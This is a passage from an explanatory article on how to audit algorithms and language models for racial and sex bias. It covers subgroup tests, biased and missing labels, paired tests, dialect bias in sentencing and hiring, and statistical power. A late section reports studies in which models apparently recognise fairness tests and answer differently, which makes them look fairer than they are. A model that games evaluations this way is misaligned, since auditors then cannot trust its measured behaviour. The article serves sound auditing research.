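| Wrongly flagged | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
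| Black | 10 | 50 | 30% |
| White | 50 | 10 | 30% |
| Both races | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The totals are perfectly equal, yet harmless Black women are five times as likely to get a flag as harmless Black men.

Checking every subgroup by hand soon becomes impossible. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, each of which a subgroup can require, exclude or ignore, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 subgroups, most of them tiny. Kearns and colleagues turned the search into a prediction problem, in which the auditor trains a second model to find, from people's characteristics, a subgroup whose false positive rate differs from the overall rate. The auditor weights each difference by the size of the subgroup, so that chance differences in tiny subgroups count for little. In the worst case this search is as hard as some of the hardest problems in machine learning, but Kearns and colleagues found that ordinary fitting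 methods worked well enough on real data.

*Multicalibration* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that applies the same idea to scores. It requires a score to be calibrated within every subgroup that a chosen family of simple rules can pick out, even when the subgroups overlap. To correct a score, the method looks for a subgroup and a score level at which the actual outcome rate differs from the score, such as 45% among people with a score of 30%, and moves those people's scores to match. It then repeats the search. Each correction reduces the model's total squared error by at least a fixed amount, so the process must eventually stop. Both methods can find only subgroups that the recorded characteristics describe, and the weighting by size gives very small ones little protection.

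The clearest real case of misleading totals comes from hiring. Bommasani and colleagues obtained four years of data from pymetrics, which screens job applicants through online games. Its models compare an applicant's play with that of current employees in the job and either recommend the applicant or don't. The data covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

Overall, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The Black rate is 90% of the white rate, which passes the four-fifths rule. Because nobody applies to all 1,746 positions, the researchers also tested each position separately. They found that 10.6% of positions fell below four-fifths for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin, and 5.3% did for Asian applicants. About 26% of applications from Black people went to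 positions that fell below the threshold for Black applicants. If the positions below the threshold had recommended every group at the rate of the group with the highest rate, 11,513 more applications from Black people and 29,320 more from Asian people would have been recommended.

Bana, one of the researchers, explained to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, that the averages look balanced if a model selects too many people from a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. Sorting the positions into broad occupations still hid most of the failures. These failures occurred even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before release and the games don't ask about race.

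When hundreds of positions are tested, some will fail by chance. Bommasani and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the results from strongest to weakest evidence and applies a stricter threshold to each than an ordinary test would, so that on average no more than 5% of the reported failures are false alarms. Without it, 17.6% of positions would have failed for Black applicants instead of 10.6%. They tested only positions with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race. Even with 30 people in each of two groups, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is at least about 36 percentage points, so many of the positions that passed may also have had disparities. The study shows that applicants from one group were rejected much more often for some positions, which is enough to call for an investigation. But it had no data on how well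 anyone would have done the job, so it can't show how many of the rejections were mistakes.

Comparisons between groups also miss people whom every employer rejects. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, which is more than independent decisions would produce. Some employers shared a model, so rejection by one guaranteed rejection by another.

### When the recorded outcome is biased

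All of these calculations depend on the recorded outcome, so label bias can let a biased model pass.

Suppose 30% of the people with a certain score are arrested again, both in group A and in group B. The score looks perfectly calibrated. But if police catch three-quarters of reoffenders in group A and only half in group B, the true reoffending rates are 40% and 60%. The score rates the two groups as equally risky, even though people in group B are 1.5 times as likely to reoffend. More test cases won't help, because they have the same error. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) makes this point about risk scores in general.

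Nobody knows the true rates, but an auditor can work out how wrong the labels would have to be to overturn a result. Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell (2020) proposed this kind of sensitivity analysis in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. On two criminal justice datasets, they found that even a small bias in the labels could cast doubt on the conclusions of a fairness test.

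A rough version of their idea could weaken one of the two main findings on PATTERN and Black men and strengthen the other. On the violence scale, 43% of Black men and 32% of white men with a high rating had a violent re-arrest, which suggests that the scale underrates Black men's risk. If police were a third more likely to arrest violent Black reoffenders than violent white ones, the true rates would be about equal and the finding would disappear. On the general scale, 55% of Black men and 63% of white men with a medium rating were recorded as reoffending, which suggests that the scale exaggerates Black men's risk. If police are more likely to catch Black reoffenders, the true gap is wider and this finding becomes stronger.

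*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* found that for violent crimes, even the direction of the racial difference in arrests depended on the circumstances of the crime. An auditor therefore can't assume that police always catch Black offenders more readily. The sensible course is to try a range of assumptions in both directions and report which results hold across that range.

A better label would help more. The Bureau of Prisons is working with researchers at Berkeley to replace re-arrest with reconviction, which would exclude arrests that didn't lead to a conviction. In January 2026, GAO reported that it was too soon to tell whether they could collect and use the data. Reconviction would also reflect the decisions of prosecutors and juries, and it would still miss people who reoffended but were never caught.

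### When the outcome is missing

The PATTERN test uses data on people who have left prison. The data for testing a bail model have a worse gap. They show outcomes only for defendants whom judges released, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date or commit a crime outside. This problem, called selective labels, distorts comparisons between groups because judges don't choose at random whom to release. If they release Black defendants only when the case for release is very strong, the Black defendants with recorded outcomes will be unusually safe compared with Black defendants overall.

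Without further information, the auditor can only set limits on how many defendants would miss court or have a new arrest if everyone were released. Suppose judges release 80% of defendants, and 20% of those released, or 16% of all defendants, miss court or have a new arrest. Had everyone been released, the rate could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the detained defendants would have done so, to 36%, if all of them would have, and that range is too wide to be of much use.

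*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) presents a way to narrow it. In New York City, the court schedule largely determines which judge a defendant gets, so defendants are assigned almost at random and different judges see similar ones. Some judges release many more people than others. By comparing these judges, a researcher can see how outcomes change as the release rate rises, and extend the trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone.

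The invented figures below are for one group of defendants. "Misconduct" means missing court or a new arrest.

| Judge | Share released | Misconduct, among those released | Flagged by the model and misconduct, among those released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 18% | 7% |
| Average | 80% | 20% | 9% |
| Lenient | 90% | 22% | 11% |
| Imaginary | 100% | 24% | 13% |

The last row continues the trend. The model can score every defendant, including those in jail, so the auditor knows what share of the whole group it flags, say 32%. Of every 100 defendants, the model then flags 13 who would have committed misconduct if released and 19 who would not. Since 76 in every 100 would have stayed out of trouble, the false positive rate is 19/76 = 25%. A test on only the people whom the average judge releases can give a lower rate. If the model flags 24 in every 100 of them, 9 of those 24 commit misconduct,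 and 80 in every 100 released people stay out of trouble, the rate is (24 − 9)/80, or about 19%. The auditor repeats the calculation for each group and compares the corrected rates.

The method depends on extending the trend beyond the most lenient judge. No data can confirm what would happen if judges released the people whom even that judge keeps in jail, and a curve could fit the data on real judges as well as a straight line but give a different estimate. This risk is smaller in a city such as New York, where judges release most defendants. The method also does not correct label bias, because its measure of misconduct still includes arrests.

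Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used it to test a machine-learning model that they had trained on New York cases without race among its inputs. The model recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This unequal treatment accounted for 77% of the total racial difference in its recommendations, and differences in misconduct explained the rest. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), by the same researchers, similarly attributes about two-thirds of the racial difference in the city's actual release rates to judges' unequal treatment of defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

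## Testing by changing one detail of a case

In a paired test, an auditor gives a model two versions of one case that differ only in a cue to group membership, such as whether the defendant is a man or a woman, and compares the outputs. If the outputs keep differing in the same direction across many such pairs, the cue is responsible, because nothing else changed. The test doesn't need recorded outcomes, so biased or missing ones can't distort it.

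The method comes from research on employers. For a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out fictitious job applications under names that sounded either Black or white, and applications with white-sounding names got more callbacks. According to *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023), they looked for names that birth certificates showed to be more common in one group, then surveyed people to find out which race each name suggested. They left out Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately Black names, because respondents didn't perceive them that way. Many social scientists consider such experiments, known as audit studies, the gold standard for detecting discrimination, according to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025).

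### Running the test

The auditor chooses an attribute that should make no legal difference and leaves out cases where it does. A defendant's occupation is irrelevant to most assaults, but in a bribery case, being a public official may be part of the offence. The auditor writes matched versions of each case, changing as few words as possible, and gives each version to the model in a separate conversation. If both versions appeared together, the model could detect the comparison and make its answers match.

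Language models choose their words partly at random, so the auditor asks about each version several times and averages the answers. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. Even at 0, where the model nearly always picks the most probable next word, the same question can get different answers.

The comparison has to be made within each case. Suppose a model gives these sentences, in months, in four invented cases:

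| Case | Version A | Version B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoplifting | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| Burglary | 36 | 38 | 2 |
| Fraud | 60 | 63 | 3 |
| Robbery | 120 | 126 | 6 |

The average difference is 3 months. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is 1.1 months if the auditor calculates it from the four differences. If the auditor treats the two columns as unrelated cases, the standard error is 33.5 months, because the sentence for robbery is far longer than the one for shoplifting in both versions. An auditor who ignored the pairing would need nearly a thousand times as many cases for the same precision.

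A regression does the same job and can handle more than two versions:

ln(months + 1) = γ + α × version + β(case) + error

Here β is a separate constant for each case, called a fixed effect. It accounts for everything that the versions of that case have in common, leaving α as the effect of the cue. Because of the logarithm, this effect is proportional, so α = 0.05 means a sentence about 5% longer.

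For yes-or-no decisions, the auditor counts how many flip when the detail changes. For example, changing the defendant from a man to a woman might flip 60 of 1,000 decisions, 40 against the woman and 20 in her favor. The 60 flips show that the model is unstable, but only the imbalance between 40 and 20 is evidence of bias. Chance alone would produce an imbalance at least that large about 1% of the time. An auditor who tests many attributes also needs to correct for multiple tests, for example with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

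The test also works on statistical scores. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, presents a tool that changes the protected attributes and a list of proxies in each person's record to the favoured group's values, then scores the record again. It flags every decision that changes. The operator can then review those individual decisions, which error rates for whole groups can't identify. But the tool misses the influence of any proxy that isn't on its list.

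### Changing a word and changing a life

The neighbourhood model in the opening example would pass any paired test on race, because race isn't among its inputs. It still gave one group an average risk score 1.5 times the other's. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a standard that covers such cases. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, with everything that group membership influences changing as well. A man who had been born a woman would probably have a different income, for example, as *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) points out. In symbols, the standard is:

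P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Ŷ is the model's output, A is the protected attribute, and X is the person's other recorded features. U stands for background facts about the person that none of these features cause. To calculate the right-hand side, the auditor estimates U from the person's record, changes A from a to a′, and works out what X and the output would then have been.

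Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that predicts accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to like red cars. Members of one group like red cars more than other people do, but they are no more aggressive. Using invented numbers, suppose a driver's taste for red cars equals their aggression, plus 2 if they belong to that group. A member with a taste of 7 has an aggression of 5, and would have had a taste of 5 if born outside the group. The table shows the risk that two models would predict.

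| Model | The actual driver | Born into the other group | Group changed, taste left at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses taste alone | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Uses taste, minus 2 for the group | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The last column shows the results of the paired test. The model that ignores group membership passes even though it overcharges members of the group, and the model that takes membership into account fails even though it charges everyone for their actual aggression. A paired test therefore shows only whether a model reacts to the cue itself, not whether the model is fair.

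Counterfactual fairness is a better definition, but it is very hard to check because someone has to specify how race affects each of the other features, and the data can't fully confirm that account. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that the auditor must first choose which alternative worlds to consider. Nobody knows how a particular defendant's life would have gone if they had been of another race. The simplest way to meet the standard is to use only features that the protected attribute doesn't influence, but few would remain in criminal justice. The paired test is popular because it doesn't require an account of how race affects the other features.

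### Eleven hundred judgments in 161 versions

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) applied the paired test to sentencing. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and chose 65 attributes with 161 possible values between them, which gave 177,100 versions. The attributes described the defendant (such as sex, ethnicity and wealth), the victim, the lawyers, the judge or the procedure (such as whether the court broadcast the trial online). The researchers told 16 language models to act as a judge in Chinese law and return a sentence in months.

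They measured inconsistency, bias, and unequal inaccuracy. Inconsistency is the share of judgments that change when the attribute changes. Bias is a systematic shift in one direction, which they estimated with the fixed-effect regression above. Unequal inaccuracy means that a model's sentences differ more from the human judges' sentences for one group than for another. A model can be biased without being unequally inaccurate. For example, if judges gave men and women 150 months each, and a model gives men 100 and women 200, it is off by 50 months for both.

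Hu and colleagues tested 15 models at temperature 0 and found significant bias in 14 and unequal inaccuracy in 14. To test for bias, they compared each attribute's values with a reference value, such as "male", which made 96 comparisons. At the 10% significance level they used, about 10 of these would look significant by chance. LFM 40B, the only model in which they did not find significant bias, had 12 attributes with significant effects, while the others had between 19 and 39.

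This calculation treats the 96 comparisons as independent, but they aren't. The results for women and non-binary defendants are compared with the same results for men, so a fluke in the men's results would affect both. All the comparisons also reuse the same judgments. If the average correlation between the significance results were only 0.05, the standard deviation of the chance count would rise from 2.9 to about 7. Eleven of the 15 models would still be more than two standard deviations above the expected 10. The finding that most of these models are biased is therefore fairly safe, but the figure of 14 is less certain. A better check would toss a coin for each judgment, reverse all of that judgment's differences on heads, recount the significant results, and repeat this thousands of times. This would show how high the count can go by chance while preserving the links between comparisons.

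Many of the effects were small, and some were strange. Four models gave sentences 3% to 7% longer when the judge had no savings than when the judge had a million yuan. Hu and colleagues write that models that respond to a defendant's sex are generally more lenient to women, as earlier research found people to be, but their detailed results are more mixed. GLM 4 and Qwen2.5 72B gave women sentences about 3% and 4% shorter than men's, but GLM 4 Flash, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemini Flash 1.5 gave women sentences 6% to 11% longer.

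Hu and colleagues give the average inconsistency as over 15% in one sentence and around 18% in the next, but their results for the 15 models average 20.6%. Two models that changed their output in more than half of the judgments raise this average a lot. It drops to about 18% if either one is removed and to 15.0% if both are. The median, 17%, is probably the best summary. The changed attributes may not account for all of that inconsistency, because the measure doesn't subtract how often a model changes its answer when the case stays the same.

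Randomness can also hide bias. When Hu and colleagues raised the temperature to 1, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, changed its output in 77% of judgments instead of 17%, and the number of attributes with a significant effect fell from 39 to about a dozen. The bias may still be there but harder to detect. They mention this explanation, which is simpler than the suggestion in their conclusion that randomness may reduce bias. Each defendant is sentenced only once, so added randomness doesn't benefit them.

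Their results give only weak evidence that more accurate models are more biased, though this is likely to be their most quoted finding. The correlation between a model's average error and its number of biased attributes is about −0.70, but much of this comes from LFM 40B. That model had by far the largest error and also changed its output most often, so any bias would have been hard to see. Without it, the correlation is about −0.42, which could easily be chance in a sample of 14.

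Newer and larger models were no fairer, but all of the models came out between January 2024 and January 2025, which is too short a period to show a trend. None was accurate enough to use. Their sentences differed from the human judges' by an average of 65 months, and the average error was 219% of the actual sentence. A sentence that is too short can't be off by more than 100%, so the largest percentage errors must have been sentences that were too long.

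### Where the facts leave room

An audit of AI models for police dispatch suggests that a demographic cue affects the answer most when the facts don't determine it. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, gave 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, invented emergency calls to rate from 1 (no police needed) to 5 (specialist response). They wrote 15 pairs of calls, five each for religious appearance, sex and race. For religion and race, one version mentioned a cue, such as a turban or a Black suspect, and the other didn't. For sex, one version had a woman and the other a man. Each model rated every version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, with varying opening and closing phrases, for a total of 19,800 classifications.

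In the six scenarios with violence in progress, such as a stabbing, the cue shifted the ranking by an average of 0.015 levels. In the other nine, such as loitering or a theft discovered later, the average shift was 0.207. All 34 shifts of half a level or more came from those nine.

Some shifts followed stereotypes and others went against them. In English, the models ranked a call about a man who left a bag in a subway station 0.385 levels higher on average if he appeared to be Muslim. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked a call about a man loitering near a monument 1.7 levels lower if he appeared to be Muslim, and the models on average gave lower priority to callers who said a man had followed them home if they described him as Black. Training against prejudice may have overcorrected, though Guey and colleagues can't tell from their data. The average effect of sex was about twice as large in Mandarin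 as in English, and the reverse was true for race. A police force should therefore test a model in every language its callers use.

The main pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the total of 19,800 classifications makes it seem. Repeating a call 30 times shows only how a model responds to that call, and each attribute had only five scenarios. Guey and colleagues also seem to have divided the scenarios into two groups after seeing the results, which makes the very small p-value for the difference between the groups hard to interpret. They used a statistical test for unrelated samples, which ignores the pairing in the data, and they mention no correction for multiple tests. The models gave calls about violence in progress the same ranking almost every time, but a five-level scale wouldn't show a slight tendency to treat one version as more urgent.

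The same problem affects a small study of sentencing by a high-school researcher. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) tested five models for two human biases, collecting up to ten valid answers per version and comparing them with published results for people. The victim effect is the tendency to think better of someone's character because they have suffered harm. People rate a victim about 0.5 points higher on a nine-point scale than the same person unharmed, and the models rated a student 0.5 to 1.9 points higher if a classmate had broken her iPad. The halo effect is the tendency to let prestige influence unrelated judgments. People make a prestigious company pay about three times as much as an ordinary one for the same discrimination, and the models made it pay 1.6 to 3 times as much.

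Liu also reports that the models, unlike people, don't give a lower rating to a sexual assault victim who had at first consented to intimacy. The evidence for this is weak because only two models answered both versions of the story, and both gave the victim the maximum score of 9 each time, so the scale may have hidden a difference. The other models refused at least one version, and Liu left refusals out. An auditor should count them, because a model that refuses to answer about one kind of person more often than another is treating them differently. The study does show clearly that tests need to be repeated, since Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards in the company scenario ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

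### Whether race can be swapped at all

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the usual reasoning behind paired tests is wrong because no one can change a person's race and hold everything else about them fixed. Her title refers to a comedy sketch that seems to do this by making Eddie Murphy up as a white man, who then gets a free newspaper from a shop. She argues that race, unlike freckles, got its meaning from slavery, segregation and immigration law, and that this meaning affects how people interpret everything else about a person.

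In her example, a man and a woman with identical CVs apply for a job wearing identical skirts. The candidates still differ, because a skirt means something different on a man. Whether rejecting him is discrimination depends on what employers owe people, which an experiment can't determine.

Kohler-Hausmann accepts audit studies as evidence of discrimination. She finds them convincing because most people agree that applicants with those credentials deserve equal treatment, not because the experiment has isolated the effect of race.

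Weinberger answers that these experiments manipulate a signal of race, not race itself. Changing the name on a CV changes only what the employer learns about the applicant's race. He compares this to testing whether authenticity raises the price of a painting. A researcher can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer, without having to turn a forgery into an original. Weinberger agrees that such a test can't explain why racial discrimination is wrong. But he points out that a claim of discrimination would be much weaker if the person would have been treated the same had they been of a different race.

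His reply works especially well for language models, because their only information about the defendant is the text. The auditor can change the text exactly and report that a model gives longer sentences when a case describes the defendant in a certain way, without needing a theory of what race is. Calling the result discrimination requires a further argument, and the distinction matters in court. The philosopher Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) note that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment, the US legal term for treating people differently because of a protected attribute. If the two were equivalent, a single experiment could establish or discredit a legal claim.

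Kohler-Hausmann's objection is stronger for decisions about places. A police department that chooses where to send officers always knows which neighbourhoods are mostly Black, and segregation means that there may be no comparable white neighbourhood. An auditor can change the description of a neighbourhood in a prompt, but that won't reveal how years of policing shaped the arrest records used to train a model. The auditor has to examine the records to find that out.

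A result also applies only to the cue that the test changed. A sentence that states the defendant's race may not affect a model's decision, but a name or dialect that suggests it still may.

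## Why a model can pass a bias test and still be biased

Many paired tests of language models use a name to suggest a person's race, which can be misleading. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models from nine organisations yes-or-no questions about people in short texts, including whether the person was hireable. When he changed only the name in a biography, all 19 models answered yes more often for Black names than for white ones, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. When he rewrote short introductions in African American Vernacular English, a dialect many Black Americans speak, all 19 answered yes less often than for the standard English versions, by an average of 30.5 points. An auditor who tested only names would have concluded that the models slightly favour Black applicants.

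### Names and dialect

The direction of the dialect result is more certain than its size. The result rests on only 15 pairs of texts, and the gap was statistically significant in 14 of the 19 models. Törnberg wrote the dialect versions by working through a list of the dialect's features, such as "ain't" and the habitual "be", and real speakers may use fewer of them at once.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models tweets in African American English and in standard English, some of them translations of each other, and asked for predictions about the writer without mentioning race. In one experiment, the models had to convict or acquit a defendant of an unspecified crime, with one such text as the only evidence. They convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in dialect and 62.1% when it was in standard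 English. In another, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the models chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for dialect and 22.8% for standard English. The models were older ones, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and real courts don't decide cases on a single tweet. Tests with Appalachian English and with deliberately garbled text suggested that a general penalty for dialect or irregular text was not enough to explain the results.

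When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant", but they associated African American English with only negative ones, such as "lazy". A comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 found that training on human feedback made the direct answers more favourable but had no clear effect on the associations with dialect. The researchers attribute this to the usual feedback data, which contain no examples that would teach a model to treat African American English and Standard American English alike.

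Törnberg similarly explains that developers have corrected the lower score for "Lakisha" than for "Emily" because it is easy to spot. His other results suggest that they fixed the results of the best-known test but left much of the stereotype in place. The Black names that raised hireability also made 18 of the 19 models less likely to call the person self-disciplined, by an average of 6 points.

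A name may also fail to suggest race to the model. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared four cues (names, dialect, earlier conversations and an explicit statement) in requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They also asked the models to guess each user's race. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time when the prompt stated their race, but only 9% to 36% of the time from a name, depending on the list of names. A test that finds no effect of names may therefore show only that the model didn't infer race from them, though a model might also associate a name with a race and still answer "unknown" when asked.

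Tonneau and colleagues tested three models on three kinds of advice. In eight of the nine combinations, at least two cues to race gave clearly opposite results about which race the model favoured. Testing with a single cue would have shown a different direction of bias from the majority of cues 32% of the time. Adding a second list of names wouldn't have helped, because different lists gave almost identical results.

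Dialect can also change a model's answers without the model guessing the writer's race. OLMo 2, one of the three models, never identified a dialect speaker as Black, yet it had the largest dialect disparities. Rewriting a sentence in dialect also changes its length and complexity, and readability predicted the answers in all nine combinations. A dialect gap therefore doesn't prove that the model has linked the writer to a race. The cause of the gap matters to whoever has to repair the model, but it makes little difference to a defendant whose written statement the model reads, because speakers of the dialect get the worse result either way.

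### The question and its setting

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate 2,019 dialect tweets and their translations from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness, first separately and then side by side. They measured bias as an effect size, the average difference between the two versions' ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes were on average 52% larger in the side-by-side ratings, and the other two models also showed larger gaps on most traits.

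Telling the models which tweet was in dialect often made the side-by-side gap even larger. This is surprising because the models in Hofmann and colleagues' study described African Americans favourably when asked directly. However, side-by-side rating didn't consistently increase the bias in other versions of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. The side-by-side study also measured ratings of character, not decisions.

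Separate ratings can hide bias partly because a five-point scale is coarse. Kondapally and colleagues found cases in which a model gave both versions similar scores but with different underlying probabilities. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, found a more extreme example in models built to return a choice with a probability attached. On questions whose text didn't contain the answer, a commercial model called Jev correctly chose "unknown" 99.5% of the time, but the probability it assigned to the other options leaned towards the stereotype. The paper cites another audit in which removing the "unknown" option turned such answers into confident stereotyped choices.

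Lukk (2026) argues in *FairFund-Bench* that earlier audits contradict one another because their formats differ. He gave 14 models requests for financial aid under names that suggested race and sex. When the models rated requests one at a time, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants on a five-point scale. When the models ranked several requests together, Asian claimants placed 0.067 places lower than white claimants, and Black claimants did about as well as white claimants.

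*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether the same reversal happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. The study sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, again using names. The models rated applications, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in fours. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests, and the reversal didn't appear. Being listed first raised an application's rank by 0.11 places. In standardised units, that is about twice the largest group effect, but the data are too imprecise to show that position matters more than group.

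The difference in cues probably explains much of why these results differ from those of the dialect studies. Vohra and Ravikiran used only names, and even Törnberg found a small effect of names on hireability. Vohra and Ravikiran also didn't measure whether their models inferred race from the names.

Newer models may also treat names more evenly. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, models shortlisted candidates with Black names at a rate 0.2 percentage points lower than those with white names (95% confidence interval from 0.5 lower to 0.2 higher). This interval excludes a gap as large as the 3.1 points in Törnberg's study, though the two studies also used different texts and questions.

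Vohra and Ravikiran also let models give equal ranks, and most of their informative comparisons involved applications of clearly different quality, so a slight preference would rarely change the order. When they ran Lukk's aid requests through the same five models, the estimates were in the same direction as his but too imprecise to confirm his findings. Neither Törnberg nor Kondapally and colleagues tested dialect on these five models, so the null result for names is no evidence that the models treat dialect fairly.

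Realistic detail can also bring out a bias that a bare prompt doesn't. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models to screen CVs and instructed them not to discriminate. With a bare prompt, racial gaps in interview rates were below about 2 percentage points. Adding a company's name, location and description of its culture raised the gap to 11 points in one model, in favour of Black candidates. The models' explanations didn't reveal the bias. In 63 cases where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the demographic cue, its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

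Measured bias also depends on the task. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova and Eremenko, 2025) found negligible differences when models with different personas took a knowledge test, but pronounced bias when the models advised people on what salary to ask for.

### Tests that look like tests

Four identical applications under four different names are an obvious fairness test. Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 among several claimants. When the requests differed only in names that suggested race, the typical model always split the money equally. When each claimant also had a different story, it split the money equally only 2% of the time, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121.

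Part of that increase may be chance. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap, ignoring its direction, so random differences raise the average instead of cancelling out, and different stories can produce more of them. But the equal splits depended on the requests being identical. Either the models recognised a test and gave the approved answer, or they treated identical requests the same way, as they should.

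Vohra and Ravikiran tried to separate these explanations by varying what differed among the four applications. They then showed each model its own request in a new conversation and asked what the request was for, once as an open question and once with a list of possible answers.

| What differed | All four ranked equal | Called a fairness or bias test, open question | Called a fairness test, from a list |
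|---|---|---|---|
| Race suggested by the name | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| A hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Race and quality of application | 0% | 2% | 70% |
| Quality of application only | 0% | 5% | 74% |

The models tied the candidates even when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties aren't specific to race. But the models described those comparisons as fairness tests just as often as the ones where race differed. Recognsing a test and seeing otherwise identical files always occurred together, so the data can't show which of them produced the ties. Either way, a tie gives no information about how the model would rank two real people, whose files are never identical.

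An auditor can easily overestimate recognition, as the last column shows. Models picked "fairness test" from the list for 74% of comparisons that had nothing to do with race, apparently because the list suggested it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) also found that a question that reveals recognition well in one model can do little better than chance in another.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In an experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), adding a sentence that announced a test greatly reduced bias in almost every model, though the bias concerned the models' own values, not demographic groups. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) studied which pronoun models choose for a person with a certain physical feature, such as a moustache. Prompts that mentioned gender or resembled a test made "they" more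 likely and "he" less likely, and small changes to prompts from earlier studies often reversed the measured bias.

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), however, distinguishes recognising a test from acting on it, and cites work in which models behaved much the same whether or not they remarked on being tested. There is still only indirect evidence that recognising a test makes models look fairer in decisions about people. Auditors don't have to settle this question, because they can disguise the comparison.

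A disguised test gives the candidates different applications and rotates the names among them. In this example, each set is a separate prompt:

| Application | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Black | White | Asian | Hispanic |
| Good | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
| Fair | Asian | Hispanic | Black | White |
| Weak | Hispanic | Asian | White | Black |

No single prompt looks like a test of race, but across the sets every group gets every application once. A model that ranks only by quality therefore gives each group an average rank of 2.5. Suppose another model ranks the same way except in set 2, where it places the Hispanic candidate with the fair application above the Black candidate with the good one. The Black average worsens to (1 + 3 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.75, and the Hispanic average improves to 2.25. The auditor also rotates the order of the list, so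 that an advantage from being listed first isn't mistaken for a preference for a group.

Vohra and Ravikiran added a placebo, shown in the last row of the earlier table. It uses the same rotation, but all the names come from one group. Any gap between the made-up groups must be due to chance, so it indicates how large a gap the method produces when there is no bias.

### How small a bias the test could have found

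A test that finds no bias is informative only if it would have detected a bias large enough to matter. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting disparities of known size in the triage rankings and running their analysis again. The analysis estimated a planted gap of 0.5 standard deviations at 0.48, and one of 0.25 at 0.19. For a gap of 0.10, the estimate was 0.08 with an interval from −0.07 to 0.22, so the analysis couldn't distinguish the gap from zero. The effects in dispute are about 0.10 or smaller.

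Adding an artificial gap to the results checks whether the statistics can detect it, but not whether the prompts can bring out a bias that the model has. A harder check is to plant a bias in the model itself. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes models given a deliberate bias in their answers to medical questions. An AI auditor then tries to identify the bias from examples. The designers matched the accuracy of the biased and ordinary examples so that the auditor couldn't find the bias just by looking at the wrong answers.

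An auditor can also calculate the smallest gap that a test has an 80% chance of detecting. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) gives this as 2.8 times the test's standard error, where 2.8 is the sum of the 1.96 and 0.84 used earlier to work out sample sizes. For Vohra and Ravikiran's first hiring rankings, that gap was about 0.25 places. The largest ranking effect Lukk had reported was much smaller, at 0.067.

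To show that a gap is small, the auditor needs an equivalence test. It starts by assuming that the gap is at least as large as some tolerance Δ, and the model passes only if the data rule that out. In practice, the whole range

estimated gap ± 1.645 × standard error

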